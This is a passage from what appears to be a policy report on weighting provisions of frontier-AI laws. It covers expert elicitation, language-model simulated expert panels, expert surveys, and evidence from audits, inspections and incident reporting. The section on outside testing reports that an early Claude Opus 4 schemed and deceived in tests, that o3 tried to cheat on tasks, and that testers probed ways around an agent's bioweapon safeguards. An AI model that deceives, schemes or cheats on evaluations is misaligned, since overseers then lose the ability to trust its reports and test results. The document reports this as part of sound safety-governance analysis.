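Another criticism is that ten calibration questions is a small sample, so luck affects the weights, and one or two experts can get nearly all the weight. Skill at those questions also may not carry over to the real ones. Sometimes performance weighting changes little. Lorenz and Fritz re-examined a well-known study that had questioned 22 specialists about ice sheets and sea level, and found that for 2050 under strong warming, the performance-weighted median was close to the equal-weighted one.

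*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke-style weighting to panels of language models instead of people. The weighting gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, and it helped most when a panel member was reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others. A small set of calibration questions was enough, though more of them made the weights steadier. The study used only questions with checkable answers, which an analyst of AI laws doesn't have.

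### Writing a question that an expert can answer

No elicitation procedure can make up for a vague question. Murray and colleagues asked experts about an AI model for which a given task is the "hardest" it can solve, and defined "hardest" to mean that the model succeeds at that task more than nine times out of ten and mostly fails at anything harder. Questions about legal duties need to be worded with the same care. The possible briefing below, for an audit duty, uses invented legal wording and illustrative figures.

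| Element | Text that the experts receive |
|---|---|
| Risk | A single incident in which a covered model helps someone cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Period | January 2028 to December 2032 |
| Legal text | "Each year a covered developer shall retain an independent auditor, who shall report to the Attorney General whether the developer has followed its published safety framework." |
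| Other provisions | Testing and incident-reporting duties are in force |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1 million per violation; the Attorney General brings two cases during the period |
| Counterfactual | The same law without the audit clause; developers commission whatever outside reviews they would choose anyway; Illinois's audit law stays in force |
| Answer | Lowest plausible value, highest plausible value, best guess, and confidence in the range |

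Each line removes one way that experts could interpret the question differently. Without the enforcement line, one expert may assume that a prosecutor actively enforces the law and another that nobody does. The counterfactual has to mention Illinois's audit law because a second state's audit requirement may add little to it. Asking for the extremes before the best guess helps keep experts from setting a narrow range around the first number they think of.

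The briefing doesn't yet ask for a quantity, because hardly anyone could sensibly estimate how far an audit clause changes the probability of a catastrophe. The analyst has to break the chain into links. Compliance lawyers, former regulators and auditors could answer this:

> Without the audit clause, in how many of 100 major model releases would the developer skip or cut short a safety test promised in its framework? In how many would it do so with the clause?

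People who test models could answer this:

> Suppose a developer skips or cuts short such a test. What is the probability that it releases the model without noticing a dangerous capability? What is the probability if it runs the test in full?

Suppose, for illustration, that the lawyers' best guesses are 30 in 100 releases without the clause and 12 in 100 with it, and the testers' are 50% and 10%. The clause cuts the probability of an undetected capability by (0.30 − 0.12) × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.072, from 0.22 to about 0.15. The rest of the causal model converts this into a reduction in harm, and then into a weight.

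Splitting the question also eases a shortage of experts. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that meaningful estimates need people with both deep knowledge of a risk domain and a grasp of AI development, and that such people are rare. Weighting a law also requires knowledge of enforcement. So each group should answer its half separately, and the two groups should then meet before the second round. The engineers may learn that the auditor would only read documents, and the lawyers may learn that a developer can satisfy the framework with a badly run test.

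Even careful briefings need to be tested before use. SaferAI's ransomware questionnaire listed both how often victims pay (30%) and how much they pay when they do ($550,000). When Lorenz and Fritz gave it to panels of simulated experts, four out of five members of each panel started from the product of the two figures, about $165,000, instead of the $550,000 payment. After Lorenz and Fritz made it explicit that the question was only about victims who pay, one model's panel came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

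### Rare catastrophes and interested experts

Cooke's method needs questions with known answers, and there are none about AI catastrophes. Analysts can ask about related facts instead, such as how many critical incidents companies reported to California in a given quarter, how often developers missed their own testing commitments, or how much a model's help improved novices' results in a study that hasn't been published yet. The answers can reveal that an expert is wildly overconfident, but they can't show that anyone is good at judging events that have never happened. It is safer to use these questions for training, as SaferAI did with simple calibration exercises, than to weight experts' estimates of a mass-casualty attack by their answers to ten questions about incident reports.

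Without such a check, fine distinctions between weights may be meaningless. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated how well government capabilities would work in different AI crises. They had few raters, so they used three-point scales and wrote down their reasons before the scores. They judged a reliable ordering more useful than a precise but noisy one. A small team could sort provisions into heavy, medium and light classes, then convert the classes into points.

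Experts with a stake in the bill may bias their answers. Someone who works for a company that the bill would regulate may understate what an audit would achieve, and a campaigner who helped to draft it may overstate it. Excluding both would leave a panel that knows little about how companies behave. Cooke's scores don't protect against this bias, because an expert can answer the calibration questions honestly and shade only the answers that matter. Asking about links in the chain helps somewhat, because experts can less easily predict how an answer about skipped tests will change the final figure than how a high weight for audits will. Delphi's anonymity can hide interests along with names, so the facilitator should record every expert's affiliations and calculate R separately for each camp. The conflict of interest doesn't matter much if the two results are close. Otherwise, the experts'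 written reasons should show which link the camps disagree about.

### Language models as simulated experts

Because expert panels are slow and expensive, several teams have tried using language models instead. Lorenz and Fritz ran the Delphi method with panels of five simulated experts, each with a different professional profile, and a model as facilitator. The panels predicted how often AI agents succeed on three sets of hacking tasks, using the results of other agents. For the two leading models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. The correlation fell sharply when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tasks, so the panels were relying heavily on prior information about those agents. They would have no comparable history to draw on for a new statute.

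The ranges were much worse than the best guesses. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* had already found overconfidence in older models. In that 2025 comparison, experts had an average squared error of 0.023, where 0 is perfect, and OpenAI's o3 model had 0.135. Current models may well have narrowed the gap.

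Close agreement between a simulated expert panel and a human one is limited evidence of accuracy, because human panels can disagree widely with each other. On a question about developing malware, GPT-5.1's simulated panel differed from one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, but the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. In SaferAI's ransomware study, simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the human ones, and sometimes fell as the assumed AI became more capable, although the question had ruled this out.

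A panel of five simulated experts provides fewer than five independent opinions. In Lorenz and Fritz's study, after one exchange of views, profiles running on the same model differed by only 0.5 percentage points, while the same profile on different models differed by 4.4. An analyst who wants diverse opinions should therefore use several models and keep the first-round answers.

Jackson and colleagues worry that it is circular for language models to estimate the risks of systems like themselves, and that policymakers may not trust the result. Both problems are worse for laws on frontier models, because those laws regulate the companies that build the best simulated experts. The training data probably also includes public argument about bills such as SB 1047, so a simulated panel may repeat the lobbying on both sides. None of these tests covered how companies respond to a legal duty, the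 part of the chain with the fewest estimates.

Simulated panels can still supplement a human study. They can find ambiguous wording before it wastes the experts' time, as the ransom question showed. They are also easy to rerun. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the sea-level exercise with newer observations, the median estimates from one model fell by 11% to 28%. A legislature may rewrite an audit clause a few days before the final vote, too late to reconvene a human panel. If analysts have already compared a simulated panel with human experts on the original clause, they can use it to estimate the change and label the estimate as provisional.

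## What surveys of AI experts say about individual measures

Several teams have surveyed AI experts about measures that appear in frontier-model laws. A survey is quicker than an elicitation panel because respondents tick boxes instead of estimating each step in a causal chain. The answers help weight provisions, but they don't measure how much risk any one provision removes.

### Twenty-seven measures, rated one by one

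For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 of the 303 specialists they invited. Respondents worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. They considered 27 measures that a developer of large general-purpose models might take, and rated how far they agreed that each would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious threats to public safety, and harmful bias. They answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "I don't know" or "not feasible". They then picked the ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

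These are the results for the measures closest to the duties in frontier-model laws. "Agreement" counts people who agreed somewhat or strongly, and the range shows the lowest and highest agreement across risks.

| Measure | Agreement, across four risks | Strong agreement, CBRN risks | Chose it in their best ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70–91% | 58% | 55% |
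| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | 47% | 53% |
| Third-party audit before release | 62–87% | 43% | 64% |
| Outside assessment of the company's testing procedure | 63–83% | 41% | 45% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | 51% | 54% |
| Advanced access for vetted outside researchers | 66–82% | 45% | 39% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% | 37% | 49% |
| Red lines, set by a third party, that trigger a halt | 51–78% | 50% | 45% |
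| Advanced information security | 36–66% | 38% | 41% |

Incident reporting had the most agreement for every risk except bias, and more respondents put audits in their top ten than any other measure. Information security looks weak overall mostly because the survey covered four different risks. Two-thirds of respondents thought it would help against CBRN threats, but only about a third thought it would help against bias, which makes sense because stolen model files have little to do with discrimination. An analyst weighting a law about mass-casualty events should use the CBRN answers, not an average across all four risks.

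The respondents disagreed more about red lines than about reporting. Similarly, most participants in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) agreed that a company should tell the public and key stakeholders if it crosses a risk threshold, but they didn't agree on what else it should do.

Access for outside researchers scored at least as high as whistleblower protection on agreement for all four risks, but far fewer experts put it in their top ten. About 39% did, barely above the 37% expected if they had picked ten of the 27 measures at random. One explanation, which Uuk and colleagues consider possible, is that outside access adds less once a law already requires audits. They also warn that people may have answered a complicated survey inconsistently.

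The list doesn't cover everything needed to weight an actual statute. It has no entry for publishing a safety framework, which is central to California's SB 53, and none specifically for the risks of using a model inside the company before release. It also has no entries for definitions or penalties.

### Agreement is not effect size

The agreement scale shows how confident people are that a measure works, but almost nothing about how well it works. An expert who expects audits to cut the risk by 5% and one who expects a 50% cut can both strongly agree that audits would "effectively reduce" it.

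Most of the measures also scored high. For CBRN risks, 24 of the 27 got agreement from more than half of the respondents. If an analyst turned those percentages into weights by dividing each by their sum, incident reporting, at the top, would get 4.8%, and the two measures at the bottom would get 2.4% each. Equal weights would be 3.7%. Weights based on agreement would therefore be close to a plain count of clauses, whether or not the measures reduce risk by similar amounts.

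The survey data can't settle how much each measure reduces risk, because experts who thought that every measure did some good could give the same answers under different weights. As an illustration, if all 27 measures matter equally, dropping audits leaves a retained value R of 0.96. If audits provide 30% of the risk reduction and the other 26 measures share the rest, dropping audits leaves an R of 0.70.

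Counting only strong agreement doesn't solve the problem, and it changes how the measures rank. For CBRN risks, audits fall from second place to joint eighth, and whistleblower protection rises from joint tenth to second.

The best-ten question helps by forcing people to choose. But all ten choices count the same, so even a measure that every respondent picked would hold only 10% of the votes. Audits got 6.4% of the votes, and that share couldn't show it if every expert believed audits provided half of the total risk reduction. The vote is better at identifying measures that few people would miss. Only 9% of respondents chose "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and 18% chose the registration of large training runs with a government. If a later panel gave registration more weight than audits, the facilitator should ask why.

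An older survey had a worse version of this problem. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 92 experts 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do, and 51 responded. On each of five practices, including risk assessment before release and third-party audits, all but one respondent (98%) agreed, so the results can't be used to rank those five. Asking what companies should do also makes the answers a poorer measure of how much each practice reduces risk, because a cheap precaution can be worth taking even if it achieves little.

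The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, has reviewed the survey, and the criticism that followed was mainly about how the team chose its sample and designed its questions. Uuk and colleagues also criticize it for covering AGI in general instead of specific risks and for not collecting experts' reasons. In their own survey, they asked experts for reasons and received about 120 pages of comments.

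### What respondents had to assume

Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This was a sensible way to stop respondents from mixing up the value of a practice with their opinion of a particular government, but it means the ratings contain no information about enforcement.

The enforcement factor is the share of a duty's potential effect that the law's powers of detection and punishment bring about. The instructions set both this factor and the strength score to 1 for every measure, so the late amendment that limited when the attorney general could sue under SB 1047 would not change any number in the table. An analyst who used these ratings as weights would have to estimate the enforcement factor separately.

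The assumption also favours some measures over others. Several respondents wrote that a risk assessment is only as good as the people who conduct it, and that a company assessing its own model has an interest in releasing it. Outside audits exist largely to deal with that problem. If respondents assume that the company does its assessment well, they have much less reason to want an auditor, and the two measures get similar scores. It also weakens the case for whistleblower protection, which matters most when a company is hiding something that the regulator hasn't found. The ratings probably undervalue audits and whistleblower protection relative to self-assessment. Even so, 54% put whistleblower protection in their best ten, perhaps because some respondents didn't take the assumption literally.

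The instructions also did not specify what companies would do without the law. The team looked for practices that some companies already follow and others don't, so one respondent could have compared an audit duty with no audits at all, and another with the audits that companies already commission. The first would be rating audits themselves, and the second the additional effect of requiring them.

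### Who answered

Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, although industry made up 17% of those invited. Academics and non-profit staff made up four-fifths of the sample. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that these groups may worry more about AI than people in companies do. Uuk was at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. A company that opposed an audit duty could easily use these facts to challenge the 64% figure, though they don't make the answers wrong.

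Respondents rated all four risks whatever their field, so only 12 of the 76 people judging CBRN measures were CBRN specialists. The sample is also small and wasn't random. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way on a result of 80%, so the gap between 87% for audits and 86% for risk assessments is meaningless.

The paper itself contains some evidence of noise. It describes two measures, "sharing safety cases" and "transparent governance structures", identically, as telling a regulator how the company makes high-stakes decisions. Yet for damage to democratic processes, 50% of respondents agreed that the first would work and 61% agreed that the second would. If respondents saw those descriptions, they were reacting to the labels or answering somewhat at random.

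How the team chose the measures helps explain the high scores. The team favoured measures that experts had already recommended and that could plausibly reduce risk. It then had 15 people at a conference rate 37 candidates, and used their answers to refine the list. A list made this way should contain few measures that experts think are useless.

The answers are also getting old, since the most capable models when the survey ran were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and their contemporaries. Opinions on audits may not have changed much since then, but opinions on technical measures such as input and output filtering could easily have.

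### How dangerous experts think each risk is

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, which asked about risks instead of measures. The comparison of American federal documents in the first section uses this survey of 272 experts. It followed the Delphi method, with anonymous rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. They came from 37 countries. Each rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

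For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100% probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

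Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it was still above 5% for all 24 and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The table covers five of the risks, including the four with the largest reported drops. The last column is calculated from the other two.

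| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | about 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | about 40% |
| AI misalignment (systems acting against human goals) | about 17% | 9% | about 45% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing) | 16.6% | 7% | about 60% |

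An analyst with separate estimates for a bioweapon and for a misaligned system can use these figures as weights to combine the two, as a later section discusses. The figures also give a rough sense of scale. Suppose a bill as first drafted would have provided a third of the nine-point drop for weapons and cyberattacks, or three percentage points. If amendments left it with an R of 0.40, it would now provide 1.2 points, 1.8 fewer than the original.

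The 95% interval for the probability given to weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15% to 27.5%, so small differences in weight mean little. Specialists in a danger also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. If the experts exaggerate every risk by the same proportion, the relative weights stay the same, but there's no particular reason to expect that. Some of the risks also overlap. An AI model that helps someone make a bioweapon fits under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so adding the two would count some of the same disasters twice.

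The study's definition of catastrophe also differs from SB 53's, which covers single incidents and has a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. On the Delphi scale, 50 deaths counts as "substantial", the middle level, and a $1 billion loss counts as "severe", one level higher, so an analyst of SB 53 needs the probabilities for those levels too. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* displays severity ratings for each risk online under the same two scenarios, and users can switch from the catastrophic level to the others. It is harder to adjust for SB 53's limit to single incidents, because the Delphi experts judged total harm over five years, including harm that builds up slowly. This is partly why environmental damage and unemployment rank high, and a law about single incidents would do little for either.

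The wording of the question changed the ranking, as it does with importance weights. Besides the severity ratings, every expert named the three risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that list but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked risks that were salient to them, or cared about something the severity scale left out.

### The missing number

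Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which mitigations would work, and they list this as a limitation. The difference between their two scenarios is the effect of an unspecified package of mitigations. They kept the description short to avoid anchoring people on figures, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One may have pictured mandatory audits and another a voluntary code.

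A larger drop also doesn't show that rules work better against that risk. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Experts may consider the risk easier to reduce, they may think that work on it is already under way, or the probability may have had further to fall because it started higher. The study can't show which of these explanations apply.

The two surveys can't be combined to estimate how much risk a measure would remove, even though one covers measures and the other covers risks. Multiplying a 21% chance of catastrophe by 87% agreement on audits gives a meaningless number, because neither figure measures the proportion of that 21% that audits would remove. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a catalogue from Saeri's group, classifies measures but doesn't evaluate their effectiveness, cost or interactions. In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues were still proposing a Delphi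 study of the effectiveness of mitigations as future work.

Such a study could keep Uuk's measures and replace the agreement scale with a quantity, such as the percentage by which a measure would lower the probability of a defined incident. Experts should also answer every question twice, once assuming an active regulator and once assuming a regulator that rarely brings a case. If they estimated that an audit duty would cut the risk by 20% under the active regulator and 5% under the other (illustrative figures), the enforcement factor for the weaker regime would be a quarter of that for the stronger one.

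## Evidence from practice on inspection, audit, testing and incident reporting

The experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues ranked incident reporting, risk assessment and audits near the top, so an analyst who follows them will assign these duties most of a law's value. Other industries have had similar duties for decades, and economists have run randomised experiments on some of these. The evidence is good for audits and inspections but much weaker for incident reporting. The evidence on outside testing of AI models consists of a few published cases.

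### Auditors whom the audited company chooses

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit since 1996. A certified auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could stay with a plant for more than three years in a row, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

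Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants, left about half under the old system, and made four changes for the rest over two years:

1. A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was probably too little to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
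3. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, a procedure called a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while back-checks of the same plants found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and the new system cut that by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly for the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

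These results give a rough idea of how much an audit clause loses when the company picks the auditor. The table uses the team's estimates for the last season of the experiment, and its last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Arrangement | Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | Readings over the limit, according to auditors | Share of violations revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
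| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 44.3% | 15.5% | 35% |
| All four changes | 38.5% | 33.1% | 86% |

If, for illustration, the value of an audit duty is proportional to the share of violations it reveals, a clause that lets the company choose and pay its auditor would have a strength score of 0.35 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.41, relative to a clause that includes the four changes. The true score may be lower, because Gujarat's regulator distrusted the old reports so much that it barely reviewed them. An amendment that removed the rules on auditor independence could therefore take away more than half of the clause's value while leaving the audit duty in the law.

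The plants also polluted less. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audit visit. For the standard measure of organic pollution in water, which had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre in plants whose waste went straight out, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. This is a real improvement, but those plants averaged 191 milligrams per litre against a legal limit of 30, so the average plant would still be far over the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

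Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations, which gave these plants the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit. The average effect also depends on a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts it from 0.21 to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues have reasons to think those readings were genuine.

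This experiment compared a good audit system with a bad one, so it can't show how much a plant would pollute with no audit at all. It also tested the four changes as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues expect that some of the changes would achieve little alone. For instance, a higher fee without back-checks would just give the auditor more money.

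### Inspections in California and Gujarat

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 eligible firms that were not chosen, matched by industry, region and, as closely as possible, size. In testimony to Congress with the same title, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. The study found no sign that inspected firms closed, shrank or cut wages more often.

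A larger study of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) gave a smaller estimate. OSHA also used a lottery to decide which of the most hazardous workplaces to visit, and the same three researchers followed 13,251 of them. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the work, the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over the year of inspection and the next three. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). OSHA visited only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, and the estimated effect on those was a 4% reduction.

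In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection under the same programme prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The 4% figure is probably lower partly because it makes no adjustment for later inspections in the comparison group. About a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery in a given year were inspected within the next three years anyway. A reasonable range for the effect of a safety inspection is therefore roughly 3% to 10%.

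Extra inspections in Gujarat did much less. During the audit experiment, the regulator also doubled the inspection rate at some plants, assigning the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that these plants became only slightly more compliant.

The two inspection studies differ in several ways that could explain this. The most important is probably which sites received the extra visits. Gujarat's regulator already used its judgment to decide where to go. Duflo and colleagues found that half of the plants had less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might have ten. Random extra visits therefore went mostly to plants that the regulator considered a low priority. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to model the regulator's choices, and calculated that the inspections it chose reduced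 pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The California lottery drew only on dangerous industries, so even a random visit there had a good chance of finding something worth fixing.

Penalties also matter. Most plants in Gujarat that were moderately over the limit had little to fear from an inspection, for the reasons found in the audit experiment.

The third difference is who benefits from compliance. An employer that fixes a dangerous machine saves on compensation and lost working time, so an inspector who points out the hazard may leave the employer better off. A plant that treats its waste water pays the whole cost, while the benefit goes to people downstream. Neither team tested this explanation, so it is a conjecture. AI developers are in this respect more like the plants in Gujarat than the employers in California, because most of the damage from a catastrophe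 that a developer's model helped to cause would fall on other people.

None of these studies measured the effect of the underlying rule, because every firm in the comparison groups was subject to the same safety or pollution law and knew that an inspector might come. Levine told Congress that his method leaves out the effect of that threat and of rules that firms obey without any inspection. The 3% to 10% is therefore the effect of one more visit when a rule is already in force. It is evidence about the enforcement factor, not the weight of the duty, and an analyst who used it as the weight would greatly undervalue the duty.

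### Incident and near-miss reporting

The best-known system for reporting near misses is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. NASA has run it since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and dangerous situations that didn't end in an accident. NASA removes the names from each report before sharing it. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

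These reports seem to be useful when the reporter has little to fear, the body receiving them has no power to punish, and an expert reads each report and sends out warnings. American railways have copied the arrangement.

It is much harder to say how many accidents the system has prevented. The system has covered the whole country since it began, so there is no comparison group. Flying also became safer over the same decades because of better aircraft, cockpit warning systems and training. The number of reports doesn't measure danger either, because people choose whether to send one. NASA warns users of its database against treating the reports as a count of how often something happens.

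Counts of reported incidents can be misleading. OSHA requires companies to keep a log of injuries. In the late 1980s it fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and Levine notes that the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, though the plants hadn't become twice as dangerous. For this reason, his team used compensation claims instead of the logs. After a law on AI incidents takes effect, an increase in reports may likewise mean that the law is working, and a year with no reports could mean either that no incidents happened or that nobody reported them.

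Experts have given opinions on how incident reporting might work for AI, but its effect has not been measured. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed discussion in December 2025 among 36 specialists from 12 countries. They thought incidents currently come to light mostly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, and that reporting rules without enforcement "document incidents faster without preventing them". They also doubted that regulators usually have the expertise to interpret what developers send them. The organisers stress that these points had notable support but were not a consensus.

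The participants also disagreed about what an incident is. Some definitions cover only proven harm, while others include near misses and hazards. The Future Society recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. This fits aviation, where most of what people learn comes from events in which nobody was hurt. It also suggests that the most damaging way to dilute a reporting duty could be an amendment that limits reportable events to those that have already killed someone, because it would keep the duty and its deadline but lose most of the warnings.

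American laws on frontier models make a company report on itself to a state that may later sue it. This makes concealment more tempting than in the aviation system, so the reporting duty relies on whistleblowers and penalties in a way that aviation's doesn't. It's reasonable to give incident reporting a substantial best guess for how much risk it reduces, with a very wide range, because nobody has measured an effect that would justify a narrow one.

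### Outside testing of AI models before release

Several outside groups have tested frontier models before their release, usually at the developer's invitation. The cases that have become public show different outcomes.

In one case, outside testing seems to have mattered. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model schemed and deceived so often in testing that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in May 2025 in the model's system card, a document describing the model's tests and risks. Anthropic said it had since corrected a flaw in the early version, and it released a later one. Because Anthropic was also running its own tests, outsiders can't tell how much of the correction was due to Apollo.

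In another case, the testing had no visible effect on the release. METR, an American non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, tested OpenAI's o3 before its launch in April 2025. METR said it had relatively little time, and it saw the model try to cheat on some tasks. OpenAI released o3 as planned. METR also wrote that testing a model's abilities before release isn't enough by itself to manage the risk.

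Third, the company may keep the model and repair its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, looked for ways around the safeguards that stop OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent from helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI said it fixed weaknesses the institute reported.

No company abandoned its model in these cases. They show that outside testing can change a release, but not how likely it is to do so. The developers decided whom to invite, how much time to allow and what to publish. Cases in which a developer ignored a serious problem found by a tester are less likely to become public, so the published record probably makes voluntary testing look more effective than it is.

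Under a voluntary arrangement, the company also decides whether to act on the result. A panel estimating the value of a duty to test should therefore estimate how often testers would find a dangerous capability and how often a finding would lead the developer to add safeguards or delay release. If, for example, testers find 80% of dangerous capabilities and companies act on half of the findings, testing stops 40% of dangerous releases. If a clause forbidding release until the problem is fixed raised the share of findings acted on to 90%, testing would stop 72%. In this example, deleting that clause would do more harm than making the tests somewhat less thorough.

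### What carries over to AI law

The conflict of interest in Gujarat's audits carries over most directly to AI. Duflo and colleagues say that in every audit market they know of, the audited party hires its own auditor, and an AI law that requires developers to hire an independent auditor has the same structure. The conflict may be worse with AI because a handful of companies would provide most of the work, so losing one client would cost an auditor much of its income. Duflo and colleagues also point out that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but they add that recent American history, including the failures of credit rating agencies, suggests that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

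The evidence on penalties also applies to AI laws, at least in the direction of the effect. Better information changed what the plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on it.

Targeting inspections is less of a problem for frontier AI. OSHA can visit fewer than 1% of the roughly 8 million workplaces it is responsible for (Conversable Economist, *Improving Regulatory Targeting*, 2024), and Johnson and colleagues calculate that it could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its visits better. Only a dozen or so companies build frontier models, so a regulator with enough staff could examine every one each year. It would still have to decide which models and tests to check at each company, and the Gujarat results suggest that it should use its own judgment rather than choose at random.

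The small number of companies makes the effect of an AI law almost impossible to measure. A lottery with 13,251 workplaces could barely detect a 3% fall in injuries, which are common, so no experiment on a dozen companies could detect a change in the rate of catastrophes, which may never happen. Researchers can at most measure something earlier in the causal chain, such as how often a developer skips a test that it promised in its safety framework.

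The auditors in Gujarat could also measure the harm directly. They took samples at the outlet, and another team could repeat the measurement with the same equipment a few days later. An AI auditor has to judge whether a model could help with an attack that hasn't occurred, and two competent teams may get different results because they prompted the model differently or gave it different tools. Back-checks and accuracy bonuses need an agreed measurement, so they can't yet help much with the harder parts of an AI audit. They could work now for simple questions of fact, such as whether the company ran a test, which version of the model it tested, and whether it reported the result correctly.

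The supply of auditors is another limit. Gujarat had 42 certified audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more volunteered than the team needed. Few organisations can test a frontier AI model, and an auditor may need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Randomly reassigning auditors every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors must do this kind of initial work, which would be a sensible way to start. Illinois's audit law is too recent to have produced any results.

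These differences suggest giving the studies to a panel as evidence rather than using them as ready-made weights. The dossier for an audit question could include the shares of violations that auditors revealed under the two systems in Gujarat, 35% and 86%. The dossier for an inspection power could include the range of 3% to 10%. An expert who expects an AI audit by a company-chosen auditor to reveal 90% of violations would then have to explain why AI auditors will do so much better than Gujarat's did.

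## Why the values of provisions do not add up

In Gujarat, honest audits led the dirtiest plants to cut pollution but changed little elsewhere, because the regulator seldom punished moderate violations. The audits' effect therefore depended on how violations were punished, which is a different part of the law. The additive formula for retained value R can't represent this dependence, because it gives each provision a fixed weight and adds up the weights of those that survive.

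### Complements and substitutes

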